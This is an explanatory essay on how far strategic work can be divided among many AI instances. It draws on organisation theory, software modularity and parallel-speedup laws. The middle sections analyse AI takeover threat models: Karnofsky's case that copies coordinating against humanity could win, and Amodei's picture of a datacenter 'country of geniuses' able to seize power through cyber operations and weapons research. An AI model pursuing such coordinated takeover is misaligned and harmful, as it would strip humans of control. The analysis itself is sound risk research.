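# How Far Strategic Work Can Be Divided Among Many AI Instances

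## What does it mean to divide strategic work among many AI instances?

An AI model is a set of files, and anyone with the files and enough computers can run many copies of the model at once. Writers on AI risk have asked what a company or government could do with a very large number of copies, and whether numbers alone could put it ahead of all its rivals. The answer depends on how far the work can be divided among the copies.

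Suppose a government asks a million copies of an AI to end the country's dependence on one foreign supplier of a battery material, a project that would keep a human staff busy for a year. Even at human pace, the copies put in 24 million hours on the first day, or some 12,000 working years. That is enough time to read every relevant customs record and patent, check the trade law of every possible partner country and draft thousands of rival plans. But a pilot plant must still run for three months before anyone knows whether the substitute material degrades. The extra labor also won't hurry a foreign minister who wants to consult the cabinet before answering an offer, and the government can't frame its second offer until it has the answer to the first.

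### A job of six steps

An *instance* is one running copy of an AI model, with its own context (the text it is working from) and its own stream of work. An *agent team* is a group of instances that work on one goal and can share tasks and results. A job is *decomposable* if a team can split it into parts, work on them separately and then combine them. It is *parallelizable* if the team can work on those parts at the same time. Many jobs are decomposable but not parallelizable. For example, one instance can write a plan and another can search it for weaknesses, but the search cannot begin until there is a plan.

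A *dependency graph* is a diagram of a job's steps, with an arrow from each step to those that need its result. The desk work in the ministry's project might reduce to this one, written as a table:

| Step | Hours for one instance | Needs the result of |
|---|---|---|
| A. Set the aims and the budget | 4 | nothing |
| B. Survey suppliers and mines | 30 | A |
| C. Survey substitute materials | 20 | A |
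| D. Survey treaties and trade law | 16 | A |
| E. Draft the plan | 12 | B, C and D |
| F. Attack the plan and revise it | 8 | E |

The *total work*, meaning the time one worker would need to do every step, is 90 hours. The *critical path*, or span, is the longest chain of steps that must follow one another. Here it runs through A, B, E and F and takes 4 + 30 + 12 + 8 = 54 hours. Three instances, one on each survey, finish the job in 54 hours, and a fourth would have nothing to do.

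Any manager would object that the surveys are mostly reading, and reading splits. So give B to thirty instances, C to twenty and D to sixteen, for an hour each, and allow one more hour in each survey for somebody to merge the notes. The surveys now take two hours and the whole job takes 4 + 2 + 12 + 8 = 26. Sixty-six instances have made the job about three and a half times faster than one instance would, and the total work has crept up from 90 hours to 93 because of the merging. A million instances could shrink the hour of reading to almost nothing. They would finish in 25 hours. (Computer scientists have general formulas for such ceilings, which start from the same two quantities, total work and critical path.)

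The schedule stays at 25 hours mainly because steps need earlier results. The draft needs the surveys, and the attack needs the draft. Someone might find a way to divide the drafting as well, but that would be a discovery about the problem, which adding more instances does not provide.

The merging hour represents another limit, *coordination cost*, which is the effort a team spends on dividing work, sharing results, avoiding duplication and joining the parts. One hour is an optimistic estimate for merging thirty sets of notes and a wholly unrealistic one for a million. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report on how AI might develop past human level, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) expect coordination friction and communication overhead to grow with the size of a collective. They also give reasons why AI instances might coordinate more easily than people do. A developer can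 copy an instance together with everything in its memory, so the copy needs no briefing. Instances can exchange information at very high bandwidth, and one in charge of the rest could in effect talk to all of them directly, without layers of managers.

Some work also has to wait for events in the world. Adding a thirty-day trial of the new material between steps E and F turns the 26-hour job into one of 746 hours, and the instances have almost nothing to do on it during the trial. Genewein and colleagues describe the same constraint in research, where purely digital researchers running at superhuman speed would still have to run experiments and wait for the outcomes. They think this applies most strongly to physical experiments and, to a lesser degree, to simulations.

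### Speed, number and quality

A million is a realistic figure. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* gave a rough estimate of 7 million for OpenAI alone, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. (The world's largest employer has 2.1 million staff.) It divided the number of tokens, or word fragments, that OpenAI's models generate in a day, about 19 trillion, by the number one worker gets through. Counting human thought at 240,000 tokens per working day gives 80 million workers. Using the number of tokens that GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, used on software tasks of known human length gives between 2.4 and 24 million. The 7 million estimate blends the two results and covers only tasks that AI could already do. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for November 2026 put the growth in capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in a year.

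These "digital workers" are units of output, though, rather than running copies of a model. Dividing a day's tokens by a worker's daily share treats all work as one pool, so the result estimates how much total work a company can buy, but not the critical path of any project.

The terms for this difference come from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A *speed superintelligence* can do whatever a human mind can do, only much faster. A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller minds, organised so that together they far outperform any existing thinking system over a wide range of fields. A *quality superintelligence* is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter" (quoted in Trazzi and Yampolskiy, *Building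 Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity*, 2018).

Running more copies of an AI makes the system more of a collective intelligence, without making any copy faster or cleverer. Katja Grace's notes for a reading group on the book, *Superintelligence 5*, list three disadvantages compared with a system that gains its advantage from speed. The task has to break into parallel parts, communication between the parts uses more resources, and no single unit of the collective works as fast as a comparable speed-based system. Her example is looking up a fact on the internet. A person working at ten times normal speed would find it in a tenth of the time, whereas ten people searching in parallel would find it only a little sooner than one. Grace also notes that organisations tend to be slow compared with the people in them. A shop assistant can stop a thief at once, but the company may have taken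 months or years to do the thinking that put the assistant there with the right procedures and incentives.

Bostrom also held that each kind of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. In Grace's summary, they differ in "direct reach" but have the same "indirect reach". A collective of human-level researchers might do the research that yields faster or cleverer successors. If so, a limit on what many instances can do directly would apply only until those successors exist, and the important question would be how well AI research itself can be divided.

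### The argument from many copies

Bostrom's book also introduced the term *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning a level of technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. An AI system that wrecked civilisation and destroyed itself would not have met this definition. Later definitions differ a little. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how states might reassure one another about powerful AI, describes the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (2023) uses a narrower definition, which requires effective countermeasures against every possible move by the opponents. The reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage* on the Effective Altruism Forum adds that the notion is relative to circumstances, since a technology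 that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Similarly, a million copies of an AI give much less of an advantage against a rival who has half a million.

*AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a 2022 essay by Holden Karnofsky on Cold Takes, makes the plainest case that copies alone could be enough to defeat humanity. It sets superintelligence aside and assumes an AI system with roughly human abilities. Training such a system takes far more computing power than running it, so whoever trained it could use the same hardware to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is about 5 to 10% of the world's working-age population, and the copies could earn money to rent more hardware. Karnofsky argues that humanity would be in serious trouble if the copies coordinated against it, because "what matters is the total number and resources of AIs vs.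 humans."

Besides its stated premise of coordination, that argument rests on an unstated premise that the work can be divided. More skilled labour helps a side get there first only if the extra labour gets steps finished sooner. Suppose two rivals race through the six-step job above, one with 66 instances and the other with a million. The larger side has about fifteen thousand times the labour but finishes only an hour earlier. If the job includes the thirty-day trial, the lead is still an hour, in a race that takes about a month.

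The toy race is unfair to Karnofsky's argument in one respect, because it treats a struggle for power as a single job with a single finishing line. In his essay, the copies trade on financial markets, recruit human allies, look for security holes in servers and do weapons research, all at once. The side with more copies can try many more routes, and it may need only a few to succeed. Looking for security holes splits well, because instances can examine different programs without waiting for each other. Weapons research splits less well where the result of one test determines what to test next. The argument therefore requires only that enough of the work that decides the outcome be divisible. Whether this is true of the work needed to gain a decisive strategic advantage is disputed.

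Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, gives a current version in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). He pictures a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" made up of millions of instances, each smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and working at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed, able to act independently or collaborate as people do. Such a country could divide its efforts among software, cyber operations, physical technology, relationship building and statecraft, and it would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to try. Dividing the work by field is the easy part. Within each field, steps must still be done in order, and work in one field can depend on work in another, as when a diplomatic threat depends on a weapon that the engineers have not yet tested.

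Amodei's picture also combines the number of instances with their speed and quality, which are worth considering separately. At fifty times human speed, three instances would finish the 54-hour version of the ministry's desk work in a little over an hour, without the other 999,997. The thirty-day trial would still take thirty days. Amodei acknowledges that the response time of the physical world, or of other software, may limit the instances. The picture's force may therefore come more from the speed and ability of each instance than from the number of instances.

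### Finishing sooner and solving more

People making claims about many AI copies often confuse whether more instances finish a job sooner with whether they can solve problems that one instance could not. Reading ten thousand contracts is purely a matter of speed, because one instance would eventually read them all and a thousand would just finish much sooner.

Repeated attempts can be mistaken for a gain in ability. Suppose an instance has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a certain proof on each independent try. The chance that at least one of a thousand tries succeeds is then about 63%, whether a thousand instances try once each or one instance tries a thousand times in a row. Using a thousand instances only produces the answer sooner.

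Using many instances adds ability when one instance would fail however long it had. Some work must be done in many places at once. For example, a single instance cannot defend ten thousand networks against an attack that strikes them all in the same minute. Other work may need a mix of knowledge that no one instance has. In an earlier paper, *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom grants that companies and the scientific community can perform tasks that no individual can, although he does not count them as superintelligences. Genewein and colleagues trace the collective intelligence of human organisations to parallel work, which overcomes the limits of one person's time and attention, and to diversity, which comes from specialisation. Copies can readily work in parallel. Their diversity is much less certain, since instances that share a model and a memory presumably share blind spots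 too. Genewein and colleagues call it an open research question how far a collective of near-identical models can achieve more than its members, and they say the gains in today's AI collectives often come from parallel work rather than specialisation. Amodei suggests that developers could fine-tune groups of copies for particular tasks, which would restore some of the variety. Grace doubts that variety is a special virtue of groups, because one fast system could take different approaches at different times.

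Speed and ability are also harder to separate than they look in the contracts example. The AI theorist Marcus Hutter, in *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), finds that if an agent and its environment speed up together, nothing changes between them except the pace. If only the agent speeds up, it can think longer before each move and so make better decisions, which an onlooker might well describe as greater intelligence. Many AI algorithms likewise return better answers the more computation they get before they are stopped. Under a deadline, then, a faster worker is also a more able one, and so is a larger team if the work can be divided. In strategic work, an opponent often sets the deadline. If a country faces an attack next month, and a defence plan would take one instance ten years but a team only a week, only the team can produce the plan in time.

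## What makes the parts of a problem depend on one another?

Whether a team of instances can do in a week what would take one instance ten years depends on how the parts of the work are linked. If each part can proceed regardless of the others, a developer can use as many instances as there are parts. If every part affects every other, the instances will spend much of their time undoing one another's decisions. Most real problems fall between these extremes, and the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon gave the standard account of such problems.

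### Strong blocks and weak links

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) called a system *nearly decomposable* when its parts form groups, with strong interactions inside each group and weak but not negligible ones between groups. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated walls between rooms, and poorly insulated partitions dividing each room into cubicles. Each cubicle starts at a different temperature.

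The table below gives made-up numbers for three rooms (A, B and C) of two cubicles each. Each entry shows how many degrees per hour one cubicle gains from another for every degree of temperature difference between them.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | C1 | C2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **A2** | 1.00 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
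| **B2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | – | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| **C1** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | – | 1.00 |
| **C2** | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.00 | – |

Suppose A1 and A2 start ten degrees apart, and the averages of rooms A and B also start ten degrees apart. The gap between A1 and A2 shrinks at 2.04 per hour (twice 1.00 for the partition, plus four times 0.01 for the leaks), so after two hours it is below 0.2 of a degree. The gap between the room averages shrinks at only 0.06 per hour. After two hours it is still 8.9 degrees, and it takes 68 hours to shrink as much as the first gap did in two.

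*Aggregation of Variables in Dynamic Systems* (Ando and Simon, 1961) had worked out the general result the year before. Each block settles in the short run almost as if the others did not exist, and over the long run the blocks affect one another only in aggregate. To predict how room B will affect the temperature of room A, an observer needs one thermometer in B rather than one in every cubicle. *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems* (Courtois, 1975) showed that the accuracy of this approximation depends on the strongest coupling between blocks and on properties of the blocks.

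Groups of instances could therefore each take a block, work apart for a while and then exchange short summaries instead of everything they had found, but only if the links between blocks are weak. If the leaks in the table rise from 0.01 to 0.25, the gap between rooms closes half as fast as the gap inside a room, so there is no longer a useful period when each room has settled but the rooms are still independent.

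The heat example also makes division look easier than it often is, because a weak link carries only a little heat. In intellectual work, a link that matters once a month may carry a fact that overturns the whole plan. If the lawyers in the ministry's battery project discover that a treaty forbids imports from the best supplier, the plan built around that supplier is useless. Simon claimed only that his theory might be relevant to other kinds of system. He also noted that consumption is an exception in the economy, because it has strong links to most other sectors. Many strategic plans have a similar exception, such as a budget that every part draws on.

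### The two watchmakers

Simon thought that nearly decomposable systems were a tiny fraction of all conceivable systems but common in nature. He explained this with a parable about two watchmakers, Tempus and Hora, whose watches have 1,000 parts each. Each time either man adds a part, there is a 1% chance that a customer telephones and interrupts him. If Tempus puts down an unfinished watch, it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of those into a larger one, and joins ten of the larger ones into a watch, which makes 111 assemblies in all.

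Tempus finishes a watch only if he adds 1,000 parts in a row without a call. The probability is 0.99^1000, or about 44 in a million. Hora needs ten in a row, which has a probability of about 90%. Simon estimated the difference in three steps:

- Hora has to complete 111 assemblies for each one that Tempus completes.
- An interruption costs Tempus about 100 parts' worth of work and Hora about five, a ratio of 20.
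- Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts for each success.

Multiplying 20 by 20,000 and dividing by 111 gives roughly 4,000, so by Simon's estimate Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long as Hora to make a watch. The exact ratio is nearer 2,000, because Simon counted five parts' work for each of Hora's attempts, although nine in ten of them run to the full ten parts. On average, Tempus adds a part about 2.3 million times per watch, and Hora about 1,170 times.

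Both men in the parable work alone, and Hora wins because he loses little work when he is interrupted. If the phone never rang, he would be slightly slower than Tempus, because joining the subassemblies brings his total to 1,110 steps, compared with Tempus's 1,000. The nearest equivalent in AI is a single instance that sometimes makes an error or loses its place on a long task, and it would also benefit from saving finished pieces. Hora's design would also let a hundred assistants build the first hundred subassemblies at once, but Simon's figure does not measure that benefit.

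Another of Simon's examples bears more directly on dividing work. A safe has ten dials with a hundred settings each, so a blind search takes about fifty billion billion tries on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the average falls to about 500, because the searcher can now learn about each dial separately. Without the clicks, a million searchers, each with a copy of the safe, could divide the combinations among themselves and work without communicating, but each would still need about 50 trillion tries on average. With the clicks, ten searchers could take one dial each and find its setting in about fifty tries on average.

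Parts of a problem can depend on one another simply because feedback arrives only for the whole. In diplomacy, for example, a government often learns that the other side has rejected its package of concessions without learning which concession was too small.

### Pooled, sequential and reciprocal interdependence

Simon's blocks differ in how strongly they interact. In *Organizations in Action* (1967), the sociologist James Thompson instead distinguished three kinds of interdependence by how work passes between the parts.

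| Kind | How the parts relate | Main way to coordinate | Intellectual example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | Each part adds to the total without needing the others | Rules and standard procedures | A thousand instances each check one customs record |
| Sequential | One part needs the finished result of another | Plans and schedules | One instance drafts a plan, then another looks for weaknesses |
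| Reciprocal | Each part's output is an input to the other | Mutual adjustment | One group picks a military route while another plans supplies, and each choice limits the other |

*The Role of Interdependence in the Micro-Foundations of Organization Design* (Raveendran, Silvestri and Gulati, 2020), a review of the field, describes Thompson's types of interdependence as increasingly complex, with each taking more effort to coordinate than the last. Thompson advised keeping the most complex interdependence inside a single unit. Where that fails, organisations use committees for sequential interdependence and task forces for reciprocal interdependence, according to *The Propositions of James D. Thompson* (Nickols, 2019).

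Large numbers of instances are best suited to pooled work, because a developer can write a rule once and give it to all of them. In reciprocal work, adding instances can make coordination harder, since ten groups that all affect one another form 45 pairs and a thousand form 499,500. High-bandwidth communication between instances would make each exchange quicker, but two groups that keep changing each other's plans would still have to go back and forth until the plans fit.

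Van de Ven, Delbecq and Koenig (1976), in *Determinants of Coordination Modes within Organizations*, added a fourth kind, called team interdependence. As Rice, Zackrison and Seibold explain in *Coordination*, it covers work that people do jointly and at the same time, as in a sports team, rather than one after another. An example from intellectual work would be a crisis staff responding together to a cyberattack.

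The evidence for Thompson's scheme is weaker than its long use might suggest. Miner, in *Sociological Open Systems Theory*, notes that Thompson's propositions were conceptual, whereas in an earlier book James March and Simon had based theirs on the empirical research of the time. Later researchers tested a related theory, that interdependence creates uncertainty and organisations need to exchange information to deal with it. Raveendran and colleagues report mixed results.

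Field research also suggests that a whole project rarely has only one kind of interdependence. *Interdepartmental Interdependence and Coordination* examined development projects in nine printed-circuit-board operations and four aircraft hydraulic tubing operations. It distinguished four ways for departments to interact (standards, schedules, mutual adaptation and teams) and noted that the coordination a project needs typically changes over its life. Thompson's terms are useful for describing a particular link between two pieces of work, but a manager who classified the whole project at the start might have to reclassify it halfway through.

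### Does the dependence come from the task or from the cut?

Early writers on organisations mostly assumed that the work and the available technology determined the interdependence, and that a manager could only cope with it. Raveendran and colleagues contrast this with Ruth Wageman's 1995 field study of maintenance and repair teams at Xerox, in which she treated interdependence as something a manager can change. The same work could go to specialists who each did one part alone, or to cross-trained people who did the whole job together.

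The computer scientist David Parnas had already made a similar point about software. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules* (1972), he divided a small indexing program into modules, or separate work assignments, in two ways. The program reads lines of text, makes new versions of each line by repeatedly moving its first word to the end, and lists all the versions alphabetically. The first division had a module for each main step, such as input, shifting, sorting and output. In the second, each module hid a design decision from the others, such as how the computer stores the lines.

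The two versions could produce identical finished programs, but the work of making them differed. Changing how characters were packed in memory meant changing every module in the first version but only the storage module in the second. Programmers could also start working separately sooner on the second version, because they only had to agree on the names of some functions and the kinds of data they took. Those working on the first had to design shared tables together before splitting up. Parnas relied on argument and a successful class project rather than measurements, and he warned that a careless implementation of the second version would run more slowly.

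He advised against dividing a program by the order of its steps, which is roughly how the six-step table divides the ministry's job. An alternative is to give each possible supplier country to a separate group, which surveys that country, drafts a deal and looks for weaknesses in it. No group then has to wait for surveys of other countries. But each group must still finish its own survey before drafting, and all the groups compete for the same budget.

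Designers can map such links in a *design structure matrix*, a table that lists the same tasks down the side and across the top, with a mark wherever one task depends on another. A single mark between two tasks shows that one feeds the other, and a pair of marks mirrored across the diagonal shows reciprocal dependence. A designer can reorder the tasks to gather most of the marks into blocks, then assign each block to one team. Reordering doesn't remove any dependences, so a designer who wants fewer has to change the design itself, as Parnas did when he hid the storage format.

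Even a complete matrix does not show who has to talk to whom. In *Organization design*, Puranam, Raveendran and Knudsen (2012) separate interdependence between tasks from interdependence between the people or units that do them. They define two tasks as interdependent if the value of doing each depends on whether the other is done. Building a mine and building a refinery meet this definition, whoever does the work. Two agents are interdependent if one must be able to predict what the other will do, though they may not need to exchange any information to do so. For example, two instances writing chapters of the same report must use the same name for a company, but a style guide can specify the name before they start.

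Copies of one AI model may have an advantage in coordinating without messages, because an instance might predict another's choice by considering what it would do itself. This would work best while both had the same information. If one then read customs files and the other read treaties, each would know things the other could not guess, and they would have to send messages.

### Cutting too finely

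*Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated what happens when designers misjudge the number of modules. The simulated firm had 30 yes-or-no decisions in five true modules of six, with many dependencies within modules and few between them. Each decision contributed a random value between 0 and 1, which changed when that decision or any it depended on changed. The firm's score was the average of the 30 values, so a random set of choices would score about 0.5.

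The designers did not know the true modules, so they divided the 30 decisions into equal groups, from one group of 30 to 30 groups of one. In each period, all the groups simultaneously considered changing one decision each, and a group made its change if that raised the group's own score. After 100 periods, the average score over 100 runs was 0.680 with five groups and 0.663 with a single group. With 30 groups, the score fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575.

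The single group's main disadvantage was speed, because it tried one change per period while five groups tried five. By period 1,000 it had reached 0.685. The thirty groups tried the most changes but gained almost nothing after the tenth period, because a change that helped one decision often made several others worse. In this model, dividing the work too finely can therefore stop it from improving, while too coarse a division mostly slows improvement.

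Modest mistakes in grouping did little harm. Six groups of five scored about as well as five groups of six, even though the six groups split every true module. This is only indirect evidence about misplaced boundaries, because Ethiraj and Levinthal varied only the number of groups and kept them equal in size.

The results changed when firms could also copy whole modules from one another. With copying alone, dividing the problem too finely did less harm than dividing it too coarsely. With both copying and local changes, having too many modules again did more harm, lowering scores by 0.0075 points for each extra module, compared with 0.0059 for each missing one. Scores were higher with 100 firms than with 10. A developer with a million instances could do the same by running many rival teams and combining the best parts of their work, which few human organisations can afford. Intel and Hewlett-Packard,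 for instance, committed to a single design for their Itanium chip, at an estimated cost of $5 billion. But copying whole modules only helps if the rivals differ, and instances of one AI model may not differ enough.

Ethiraj and Levinthal quote a press account of the Itanium project that illustrates a poor division of work. As many as 500 engineers and other specialists worked on the chip, in groups that did not know exactly how their modules would fit together. When the modules first came together, in mid-1996, the chip was too big to make economically. A new manufacturing process solved that, but engineers then began adjusting modules to speed up slow signals, and a change to one module could force several hundred people to redo work.

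### Why a good split is hard to share out

Somebody must divide the problem into pieces before the instances can work separately. Parnas noted that work on modules could not begin until the interfaces between them were specified. Staudenmayer (1997), in *Managing Multiple Interdependencies in Large Scale Software Development Projects*, compared six projects at Microsoft and the telecommunications company Lucent, using 71 interviews, observation and project documents. The best-performing teams treated the pattern of dependencies as something they could design, and made critical decisions early to simplify later coordination. Six projects are too few to prove the point, and she presented it as a hypothesis to be tested.

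Finding the best split is also a hard computing problem. Ethiraj and Levinthal cite work showing that designing large interacting systems is NP-complete, which means no known method is guaranteed to solve every case in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. Thirty decisions can be grouped in about 8.5 × 10^23 ways. A million instances, each checking a million groupings a second, would take about 27,000 years to check them all. The search need not be exhaustive, though, and the simulation suggests that a nearly correct grouping is often good enough.

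A more serious difficulty is that people often discover the dependencies only by doing the work. Raveendran and colleagues make this point about modern organisations, where tasks are often unclear until somebody has attempted them. Intel's engineers put their modules together and found that the chip was too large. A team in that position has to try one way of dividing the work and learn what goes wrong before it can try another.

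Extra instances can still help with parts of this. Thirty decisions form 435 pairs, so 435 instances could each examine one pair and report whether the two decisions seem to affect each other. Others could test rival splits on small trial versions of the job. Pairwise checks would miss some cases, such as two decisions that conflict only when a third goes a certain way. All the groups must eventually adopt the same interfaces, so somebody has to compare the results and choose. That choice would be much harder with a million interacting pieces than with thirty. Ethiraj and Levinthal advise designers who are unsure to favor fewer, larger modules, which would leave most of a million instances without a module of their own.

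It is easier to find a way to divide a problem when someone has solved a similar one before. Parnas found that one way of dividing a language translator worked for both a compiler and several kinds of interpreter, even though these run programs in different ways. Many of the routines needed only slight changes. A developer could likewise save a division of labour that worked for one trade negotiation and give it to a new team of instances for the next. The first team to attempt an unfamiliar kind of problem would have no earlier division to reuse.

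## What is the most that extra workers can speed up a job?

Since the 1960s, when computer engineers first had to choose between one fast processor and many ordinary ones, they have been calculating how much faster a job goes when the work is divided well. Their formulas apply to any kind of worker and need only a few facts about the job.

### The part nobody can share

Let one worker take one unit of time over a whole job, and let p be the share of the job that a team can split evenly. The rest, 1 − p, takes as long as it ever did, while N workers get through the shared part in p/N. The speed-up is the old time divided by the new one:

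S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the argument at a conference in 1967. *Scalability in Computing and Robotics* (2020) notes that others wrote down the equation later. As N grows, p/N shrinks towards zero, so S approaches 1/(1 − p) but never exceeds it.

A million workers speed up a job about 100 times if they can share 99% of the work, and about 9,900 times if they can share 99.99%. At 99%, almost all of them are superfluous, because a hundred workers already make the job 50 times faster and a thousand make it 91 times faster. Adding a second million would raise the speed by about 0.005%, while halving the part that can't be shared, from 1% to 0.5%, would double the speed.

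The answer therefore depends on a fraction of a percent that is very hard to estimate. Nobody can tell from a plan for breaking a blockade, for example, whether 1% or 0.01% of the work can't be shared. The ministry's battery project is easier to judge. The three surveys make up 66 of its 90 hours of desk work, so p is 73%, and dividing them among any number of instances can make the job at most 3.75 times faster.

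### Doing a bigger job instead

The computer scientist John Gustafson replied in 1988 that people rarely leave the job the same size when they get more processors. A weather office with a bigger computer runs a finer forecast in the same number of hours. Let s be the share of the team's own running time that goes on unshareable steps. During the rest of the time all N workers are busy, so a single worker would need s + (1 − s)N times as long to do the enlarged job:

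S = s + (1 − s)N

When s is 1%, Gustafson's formula gives a million workers a speed-up of 990,000. This is consistent with Amdahl's result because Amdahl held the size of the job fixed, whereas Gustafson held the time fixed.

The ministry's plan shows both effects. If a million instances each read for one hour, and merging their notes takes no time, the plan is ready after 25 hours. One instance would need 1,000,024 hours to do the same reading and drafting, so the speed-up is about 40,000. But 66 instances reading for one hour each would also have a plan ready after 25 hours. The other 999,934 hours of reading are useful only if they improve the plan, and there are only so many suppliers to read about.

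Gustafson's reply suits strategic work that has a fixed deadline and in which each extra piece is useful on its own. A country expecting a cyberattack next month can have instances check ten thousand networks instead of ten, and each network they secure is a gain. The reply suits a race to a single result much less well. A larger team on a weapons project can test more candidate materials at each stage, which may improve the final choice, but the project still has the same number of stages. Naam (2026), in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, similarly argues from current data that extra agents help more with solving many problems quickly than with solving harder ones.

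### Total work and the longest chain

Amdahl's formula divides a job into a part that can be shared among workers and a part that can't. Most jobs have a more complicated structure, and a bound that the mathematician Richard Brent published in 1974 accounts for that structure using total work and span.

Cut the job into steps of one hour each and sort them into layers. The first layer holds the steps that need nothing, the second holds those that need only results from the first, and so on, which makes the number of layers equal to the span. If a layer has m steps, N workers finish it in at most m/N + 1 hours, where the extra hour allows for a last batch that doesn't occupy everyone. Adding up the layers gives

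time ≤ total work / N + span

With N workers, a job takes at least as long as its span, which is the time needed for the longest chain of steps that must be done in order. It also takes at least the total work divided by N. Working layer by layer takes at most the sum of these two times, so it never takes more than twice the best possible time.

With the surveys split into one-hour pieces, the ministry's job has 93 hours of total work and a span of 26 hours. Ten instances are sure to finish within 9.3 + 26 = 35.3 hours. Sixty-six are sure to finish within 27.4 hours, and no team can finish in under 26 without splitting the steps further. Dividing total work by span gives 3.6, a rough estimate of how many workers the job can use. A team a few times that size gets most of the possible speedup.

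A very large project can use a very large number of workers. Suppose a campaign needs a million working years of labour, and its longest chain of tasks that must be done in order takes five years. A million instances working at human pace would finish it within six years, and ten million within 5.1. Whether real campaigns look like this depends on how long their tasks take and which tasks must wait for others. Brent's bound also assumes that passing results between workers takes no time.

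### When more workers produce less

Suppose each piece of work takes an instance 99 minutes alone and then one minute with a coordinator, who can deal with only one instance at a time. The team can then finish at most one piece a minute. A lone instance finishes one every hundred minutes, so a team of any size can produce at most a hundred times as much as one instance. This is Amdahl's ceiling again, caused here by instances queuing for the coordinator.

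Now suppose a longer queue also slows the coordinator down, because each request has to fit with all the others that are waiting. Gunther (2008), in *A General Theory of Computational Scalability Based on Rational Functions*, analysed a repair shop of this kind and derived from it what he calls the universal scalability law:

C(N) = N / (1 + a(N − 1) + bN(N − 1))

C is the team's output as a multiple of one worker's. The coefficient a measures time lost waiting for something that only one worker can use at a time, and b measures time spent keeping everybody's information consistent, which grows with the number of pairs of workers. When b is zero, the formula becomes Amdahl's law, with a in place of 1 − p. When b is above zero, output peaks at N = √((1 − a)/b) workers and then falls.

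With a = 0.01 and b = 0.000001, the speedup peaks at 995 workers. In the coordinator example, this value of b means that each request in the queue adds only 0.006 seconds to the minute that every other request takes. The table compares the three formulas, using 1% for the unshareable part in each.

| Workers | Amdahl: speed-up on a fixed job | Gustafson: speed-up on an enlarged job | Gunther: output with b = 0.000001 |
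|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.2 | 9.9 | 9.2 |
| 100 | 50.3 | 99 | 50.0 |
| 1,000 | 91.0 | 990 | 83.4 |
| 10,000 | 99.0 | 9,900 | 49.8 |
| 100,000 | 99.9 | 99,000 | 9.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 100.0 | 990,000 | 0.99 |

In the last row, a million workers produce slightly less than one worker would alone. A sensible developer would switch off all but a thousand instances, or split the million into groups that rarely need to consult one another. Gunther's formula also describes the worst case, in which all the workers make their requests at the same moment. If the requests are spread out, the team does better than the table suggests.

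The size of b depends on the kind of work. Gunther lists parallel text search and read-only queries among the tasks where b is zero, and online reservations and database updates among the worst, because many workers write to the same records. A million instances reading customs files resemble the text search, while a million editing one war plan are more like a reservation system, in which every booking changes what is left for everyone else. For output to peak at a million workers, b would have to be about a million times smaller than in the table, and even then a would limit output to about 100 times one worker's.

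Measurements on small teams can't show which formula holds for a million agents. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 475*, summarises an analysis by the philosopher Toby Ord in which a team of four AI agents used about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each agent used half as many tokens as the single agent, so in theory the team could finish in half the time. Under Amdahl's law, a speed-up of two from four workers implies p = 2/3 and a ceiling of three. Ord instead describes a parallelization penalty under which using ten times as many agents achieves as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens, with no ceiling. Extended to a million agents, far beyond any such measurement, that rule gives a gain of between 700 and 16,000 times.

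### Problems that may be sequential by nature

All of these formulas assume a fixed division of the job, but a cleverer method might divide it better. For example, one worker adding up a million numbers has to do 999,999 additions one after another. With half a million workers, each can add one pair, then a quarter of a million of them can add the resulting pairs, and so on until the twentieth round produces a single total.

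Complexity theorists, who study how much time and memory problems need, describe this difference using two classes of problems, *P* and *NC*. P contains the problems that one computer can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. NC contains the problems that many processors can solve in a time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the logarithm of the size, provided the number of processors grows no faster than a fixed power of the size. Addition is in NC. Every problem in NC is also in P, since one processor could do all the work in turn. Whether every problem in P is also in NC is an old open question.

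The best candidates for problems outside NC are the *P-complete* ones. One is to compute the final output of a circuit of simple logic gates, given the wiring and the inputs. Each gate has to wait for the gates that feed it, and a circuit can be very deep. A parallel machine can quickly translate any problem in P into this one, so a fast parallel method for evaluating circuits would give one for everything in P. Most researchers think no such method exists.

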